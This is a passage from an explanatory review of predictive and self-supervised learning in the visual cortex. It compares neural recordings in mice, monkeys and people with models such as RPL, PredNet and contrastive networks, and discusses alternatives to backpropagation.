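The first part of the loss penalises the difference between the prediction, W z₂₃, and layer 5's actual activity. On its own, it would allow collapse, because both layers could settle on a constant. The second part prevents this by requiring layer 5's activity to contain enough information to reconstruct its input through decoding weights, D. Only the prediction loss trains the connections into and out of layer 2/3. The paper's *Author Correction* (October 2025) replaced an outdated diagram of the model and a bracket that had labelled the whole difference as the prediction, but it did not change the loss.

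Each training input was a striped patch of 28 × 28 pixels in one of ten orientations, 18 degrees apart. The context specified whether the next patch would turn 18 degrees one way, 18 degrees the other way or not at all. After training, a linear probe on layer 2/3's output identified the upcoming orientation 93% of the time, and one on layer 5 identified the current orientation 89% of the time. An untrained model scored 11%. When Nejad and colleagues removed layer 4's delay, layer 2/3 could no longer predict reliably. When they moved the patches around at random, layer 2/3 predicted a blur over the possible positions, as PredNet did with an unpredictable thumb.

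To train the connections into layer 2/3, the program uses the strengths of the connections from layer 2/3 to layer 5, which is the same kind of information that backpropagation uses. Nejad and colleagues also sent the error back through fixed random connections instead, as Guerguiev and colleagues did with handwritten digits. Layer 2/3 still learned to predict, but it did not learn to without any feedback. The error travels back only a short way in this model, so the result is only weak evidence about how a deep chain of cortical areas could learn together.

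### Which recordings the model reproduces

To simulate the frozen stripes, Nejad and colleagues trained the model on made-up running speeds that rose by 1, fell by 1 or stayed the same at each step, with the visual motion equal to the speed plus noise. Then they set the motion to zero. If layer 2/3 predicts an activity of 0.8 in layer 5 and the actual activity is 0.2, the prediction loss is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. This loss rises at a rate of 0.6 as the prediction increases and falls at the same rate as layer 5's activity increases, so the error is positive in layer 2/3 and negative in layer 5. The recorded neurons showed the same signs in the two layers.

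The match is weaker than it sounds. The model has no neurons that signal errors, so Nejad and colleagues compared a gradient, which the program computes, with a voltage recorded in a living cell. Any loss that subtracts one layer from the other also produces opposite signs almost automatically. Two further matches are more informative. The model's errors grew with running speed, as the recorded responses did. When visual motion varied independently of running during training and then resumed after a pause, the signs swapped, as they did in Jordan and Keller's mice. However, mice that had learned to link running with visual motion responded two to three times as strongly to a mismatch as mice that hadn't, whereas the model's responses were about equal in the two cases.

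The model also matches two findings that don't involve mismatches. First, in experiments, the connection from a layer 2/3 neuron to a layer 5 neuron weakens when the layer 5 neuron is slightly excited and strengthens when it is strongly excited. The model's learning rule produces the same pattern because the weight change depends on layer 5's activity minus the prediction. Second, in both the model and recordings, a given image activates a smaller share of neurons in layer 2/3 than in layer 5.

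Nejad and colleagues acknowledge that how real neurons could carry the error is an open question. One suggestion is that rapid bursts of firing from layer 5 carry it to layer 2/3, separately from ordinary activity. They also propose an experiment that artificially excites one layer or the other during a mismatch. Exciting layer 5 should make the errors in layer 2/3 shrink and then change sign, while exciting layer 2/3 should strengthen the errors in layer 5.

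### What the extra activity encodes

*High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* (2024) explains that the usual evidence that the cortex computes prediction errors is a larger response to unexpected input. But a network that learns from errors needs the difference between the input and its prediction, not just a signal that the prediction was wrong. It uses that difference to weaken the wrong prediction and strengthen the right one.

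In *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* (2024), Furutachi, Franklin and colleagues tested whether neurons carry this difference. Mice ran for food through a virtual corridor whose walls showed striped patterns in a fixed order, A, B, A, B. After five days, the experimenters sometimes replaced an expected pattern with a new one, C. Neurons in layer 2/3 of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area for vision, responded more strongly to C when it was unexpected than later, when it appeared every time.

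They then varied the expected and unexpected patterns separately. In one test, C sometimes replaced B and sometimes replaced A. In the other, either C or another new pattern, D, replaced the expected one.

| What the extra activity might encode | C in place of A or of B | C or D, both unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| The difference from the prediction | Responses differ | Responses differ |
| Surprise in general | Same response | Same response |
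| The unexpected pattern, amplified | Same response | Responses differ |
| Recorded | Nearly the same | Different neurons respond |

The responses to C in the two places had a correlation of 0.91 across neurons. Only amplification fits both tests. The amplification occurred in the neurons most selective for the unexpected pattern, and it depended on one class of inhibitory cell. When Furutachi and colleagues silenced those cells, responses to unexpected patterns shrank and responses to expected ones stayed the same.

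This fits poorly with the idea that these neurons broadcast a teaching signal like the one in PredNet. If a mouse expects B and gets C, a difference signal should be positive for C and negative for B, and the negative part would identify the prediction to weaken. Amplifying C leaves out the negative part. Furutachi and colleagues did find neurons that responded when an expected pattern was missing, but those neurons stayed quiet when another pattern took its place. The negative signal could still exist in other layers, or inside cells where this kind of recording can't detect it. Amplification might also help learning in a cruder way, by making connections change more when something unexpected happens.

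*Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result. Neurons in the primary visual cortex responded strongly to an image that broke a learned sequence, and this response depended on feedback from a higher area. But they responded no less to an image when the sequence made it predictable than when it appeared in a neutral context. Under the classic theory, the response to the predictable image should be weaker, because feedback suppresses what it predicts.

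### New things at the end of an eye movement

People move their eyes several times a second, so the brain could use each glimpse to check a prediction made from the previous one. In *During natural vision, semantic novelty modulates fixation-related processing in primate cortex*, Raghavan, Madsen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in brain recordings from people and monkeys watching films. They cut out the small patch at the centre of each gaze, ran it through an encoder trained with SimCLR, and measured how much its representation differed from that of the previous patch. The difference would usually be small when the gaze moved from one part of a face to another, and large when it moved from a face to a car.

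Larger eye movements tend to land on things that differ more from what the eye was just looking at, so the model also included the size of each movement, brightness, contrast at different scales and motion. Novelty still improved the prediction of brain activity at all 64 scalp electrodes, across 3.4 million eye movements from 79 people. With electrodes inside the skull, 636 of 5,782 human sites and 24 of 50 monkey sites responded to novelty, mostly in visual areas, and the strongest effects were increases in activity. The effect was weaker for still pictures than for films.

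Raghavan and colleagues speculate that novelty works as a prediction error that tunes the visual system. They measure novelty as the error of a very simple predictor, which always guesses that the next glimpse will look like the last. The brain can predict better than that because it already receives a coarse view of the place where the eyes will land. Activity over the front of the head changed about 30 milliseconds before the eyes settled, so the brain had probably anticipated some of the novelty, and that part isn't a prediction error. The study also measured responses, not learning, so a further experiment would be needed to show that glimpses with larger responses change later perception more.

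### A recurrent model that predicts representations

If cortical neurons mostly pass on what they represent, a model that keeps its errors local may fit the recordings better. Mohammadi, Halvagal and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures*, built one and called it recurrent predictive learning (RPL). An encoder turns each video frame into a representation z. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, combines these into a summary c. A predictor f then predicts the encoder's output a short time later:

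loss = ‖ sg(z at the later time) − f(c now) ‖²

where sg is the stop-gradient, as in V-JEPA 2. RPL uses no masks, decoys or slowly averaged teacher. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, it avoids collapse partly because the predictor learns faster than the encoder. This can help in the two-weight network from the first section, which collapsed even with a stop-gradient when its output weight started at 2. If the output weight learns 100 times as fast as the hidden weight, it reaches its correct value of 0.4 while the hidden weight has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.46.

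RPL was trained on about 5.7 hours of artificial video in which one of eight cartoon animals drifted and turned inside a square. Linear probes could decode the animal's identity, position, velocity, orientation and turning speed from RPL almost as well as from a network trained on labels. A version that instead trained the predictor's output to change as little as possible, the idea behind Halvagal and Zenke's earlier rule, kept identity and position but mostly lost velocity and orientation. This makes sense because the output changes by the same amount whether a video runs forwards or backwards, so that objective does not reward representing the direction of motion.

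The probes also did worse when the recurrent network had to predict its own later summary instead of the encoder's output, and the gap grew as the researchers added noise or dropped frames. Mohammadi and colleagues suspect that a recurrent network can generate a predictable signal that has little to do with the input.

In another version, six small circuits each had their own encoder, memory and predictor, and no gradients passed between circuits. The later circuits represented the animals' movements about as well as the version trained end to end, but backpropagation still trained the weights within each circuit.

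### Comparisons with recorded sequences

Ekman and colleagues (2023) repeatedly showed people items A, B, C and D in order at four places on a screen. Later, when only one item appeared, activity also rose in the parts of the primary visual cortex that respond to the places that normally came next, but not in the parts that respond to earlier places. Mohammadi and colleagues trained 35 small RPL networks on such a sequence and found the same pattern, with weaker responses for places further ahead.

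The other comparison uses "oddballs". Bellet and colleagues (2024) showed monkeys groups of four images, either one image four times (xxxx) or one image three times and then a different one (xxxY). In a block where xxxY is usual, the final Y is odd compared with the three images before it, and xxxx is odd compared with the rest of the block. Neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, represented both kinds of oddness. After training on the same images, RPL's summary c also represented both. The match is qualitative and has gaps. For example, the activity pattern that marked the odd group in the monkeys also responded briefly to an odd final image, but the corresponding pattern in the model did not.

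The journal *eLife* called the idea "valuable" and the evidence "incomplete". A reviewer of Mohammadi and colleagues pointed out that the cartoon animals move very predictably. Movement in natural scenes is often uncertain, so a network that predicts representations may keep the content and drop the motion, as happened when LeWorldModel lost the ball in Pong. Results were weak on real video of mice in an open arena, where the probe explained about 8% of the variance in the mice's velocity. A network trained on labels reached only 19%, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to the mice sitting still for much of the video.

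Reviewers also asked how neurons would implement the stop-gradient, and which part of the model corresponds to recorded activity. Mohammadi and colleagues replied that they had compared recordings with the summary c, not with the prediction error, which in RPL stays inside a circuit and changes only its connections. In support, they cite Furutachi and colleagues' amplification result and a 2026 study by Vasilevskaya and colleagues, who tested how layers 2/3 and 5 influence each other and concluded that no standard version of predictive processing fits. If the error never leaves the circuit, it is harder to record, and a theory that predicts few error neurons is harder to test by looking for them.

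### Mice that learned without reward

None of the recordings described so far shows the cortex learning from an error. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, came closer by measuring how unrewarded experience changes the cortex. They recorded up to about 90,000 neurons at once while mice ran through virtual corridors. One group ran through corridors with natural textures, such as leaves or circles, on the walls. These mice got water in one corridor and learned to lick there in anticipation. A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods without reward, and a third ran through corridors with simple stripes.

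The researchers counted the neurons that responded differently to the two corridors. For each neuron, they divided the difference between its average responses in the corridors by the typical spread of its responses. A neuron that averaged 1.2 in one corridor and 0.8 in the other, with a spread of 1, would score 0.4, above their threshold of 0.3. After about two weeks, many more neurons passed the threshold in a group of visual areas towards the middle of the brain, and the increase was similar with and without reward. The mice that ran past stripes showed no such change, so the increase depended on the particular images.

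The match extended to a second leaf texture. Naive mice represented it much like the first, but after more exposure the two representations became more distinct, even in mice that had no reason to treat the textures differently.

To check whether the changes were useful, Zhong and colleagues ran a separate experiment in 23 mice, without neural recordings. Eleven mice ran past natural textures for ten days without reward, seven ran past stripes and five had no pretraining. All then learned to lick in one of two corridors with natural textures, and the mice that had already seen these textures learned faster. After five days of training, all three groups distinguished the corridors well, so the exposure sped up learning but was not necessary for it.

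This is good evidence that reward isn't needed for much of the change in the visual cortex, including changes that earlier studies usually attributed to learning a task. It is weaker evidence about the role of prediction errors, because the experiment neither blocked nor measured them. A Hebbian rule with no prediction in it might produce the same changes, and Zhong and colleagues leave comparison with self-supervised models to future work. The mice were also between 2 and 11 months old, so they could already see. The same limits apply to experiments in monkeys, where repeated exposure to images linked in time changes neurons in a late stage of object vision without reward. Halvagal and Zenke simulated one such experiment, by Li and DiCarlo.

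### Label-free networks as models of the visual cortex

Researchers can also test sufficiency by training networks without labels and comparing them with the cortex. They typically show the same images to an animal and a network, fit a weighted sum of the network's unit activations to each neuron's responses, and test the fit on new images.

Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, describe the best-known result, by Zhuang and colleagues (2021). Contrastive networks, which learn by matching views of the same picture, predicted the responses of individual neurons in monkeys' early, middle and late visual areas as well as networks trained on labels did. They also did better than networks trained to reconstruct images, colour them in or estimate depth, and better than PredNet, the system based most directly on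 the idea that the brain predicts its input. PredNet also differs from the others in design, which may explain part of the gap. When Zhuang and colleagues trained on the SAYCam recordings instead of photographs, the fit was weaker but mostly held up.

Human data show a similar pattern. *A Visual Encoding Model Based on Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) made a cleaner comparison by using the same ResNet-50 for supervised and contrastive training. The contrastive version predicted responses in several visual areas as well as the supervised one or slightly better. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) reports that a network trained with the Barlow Twins loss developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words, like those in the human visual system, although neither its design nor its training task specified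 these categories.

The mouse comparison has the largest gap in favour of label-free training. According to *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023), a shallow contrastive network with low-resolution input matched a mouse's neurons about 90% as well as another mouse's neurons did, compared with 56% for a deep network trained on labels. The networks also differ in depth and resolution, so the gap can't be attributed to the training objective alone. In mice, unlike in monkeys and people, a network's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs didn't predict how well it fitted the neurons.

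These results weaken the argument that only labels can produce representations like those of the visual cortex. But even if label-free and label-trained networks match the cortex about equally well, that can't establish which kind of learning the cortex uses. Luthra and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect similar results, since the contrastive loss is close to a supervised one when there are many classes. Both kinds of network were also trained with backpropagation, so the comparisons test only the source of the target and leave open how an error reaches the deeper layers. Most of the contrastive networks were trained on ImageNet, whose photographs were picked by hand.

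### Other ways to assign credit

In prospective configuration, a rival to backpropagation, the network's activity first settles into a state that fits the target better, and the weights then change to make that state permanent. In backpropagation, the weights change first, and the activity changes as a result.

Suppose a network connects the sight of a kettle to one hidden unit, and the hidden unit to predictions of a whistle and of steam. All the weights and activities start at 1. The kettle then steams but doesn't whistle, so the targets are 1 for the steam and 0 for the whistle. The hidden unit moves to the value that minimizes the sum of the squared mismatches. The input and the steam pull it towards 1 and the missing whistle pulls it towards 0, so it settles at 2/3. Each weight then changes in proportion to the mismatch at its output and the activity at its input. The table shows the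 predictions after one step of size 0.1.

| | Whistle | Steam |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| Target | 0 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Compared with a network that settles first, backpropagation corrects the whistle two and a half times as much but disturbs the steam more than eight times as much. In simulations, networks that settle first learned faster than backpropagation when they had to update after every example, as animals do, and they reproduced several results from experiments on learning in people and rats. In the usual form of these networks, the mismatch must still travel back through connections that mirror the forward ones. Prospective configuration also needs a target, which could be either a label or the next input. It is an alternative to backpropagation and is compatible with learning by prediction.

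In *Meta-Representational Predictive Coding*, Ororbia, Friston and Rao (2025) tried to build a model that learns without labels or backpropagation. The model takes a series of glimpses of an image. In each glimpse, separate streams receive sharp central patches and a blurrier view of the surroundings. Each stream predicts the activity of the others, and every connection changes by a local rule based on the prediction errors. The model chooses where to look next partly based on where its predictions were worst. Unlike PredNet, it does not need to reconstruct the image. This is close to what the strong claim about the cortex requires, but the team's illustrations use handwritten digits, which are much simpler than natural video.

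*Learning from error predictions rather than prediction errors* questions whether prediction errors are the right quantity when people learn by imagining an action. Suppose someone wants to throw a ball 10 metres, expects the planned throw to go 8 and then sees it land at 7. The prediction error is 1 metre, the gap between the forecast and the result, and the performance error is 3 metres, the gap between the goal and the result. The 2-metre gap between the forecast and the goal exists before the ball leaves the hand, so the thrower can use it to improve the plan without throwing. Calculating this gap requires a goal as well as a forecast. The theory assigns the calculation to loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Decades of recordings have found activity resembling error signals in the dopamine system and the cerebellum.

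Reward is the most obvious source of such a goal, and Zhong and colleagues found a signal related to it. In visual areas towards the front of the brain, one group of neurons became active in the rewarded corridor several seconds before the mouse first licked, and became less active when the water arrived. The group appeared only in mice that had learned the task. When the second leaf texture was new, these neurons were more active on runs in which the mouse licked. Their activity faded after the mice had learned that this texture brought no water. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this signal may be needed for learning with reward. In the pretrained mice, ten days of unrewarded running made the textures easier to tell apart, but the mice still needed the water to learn where to lick.
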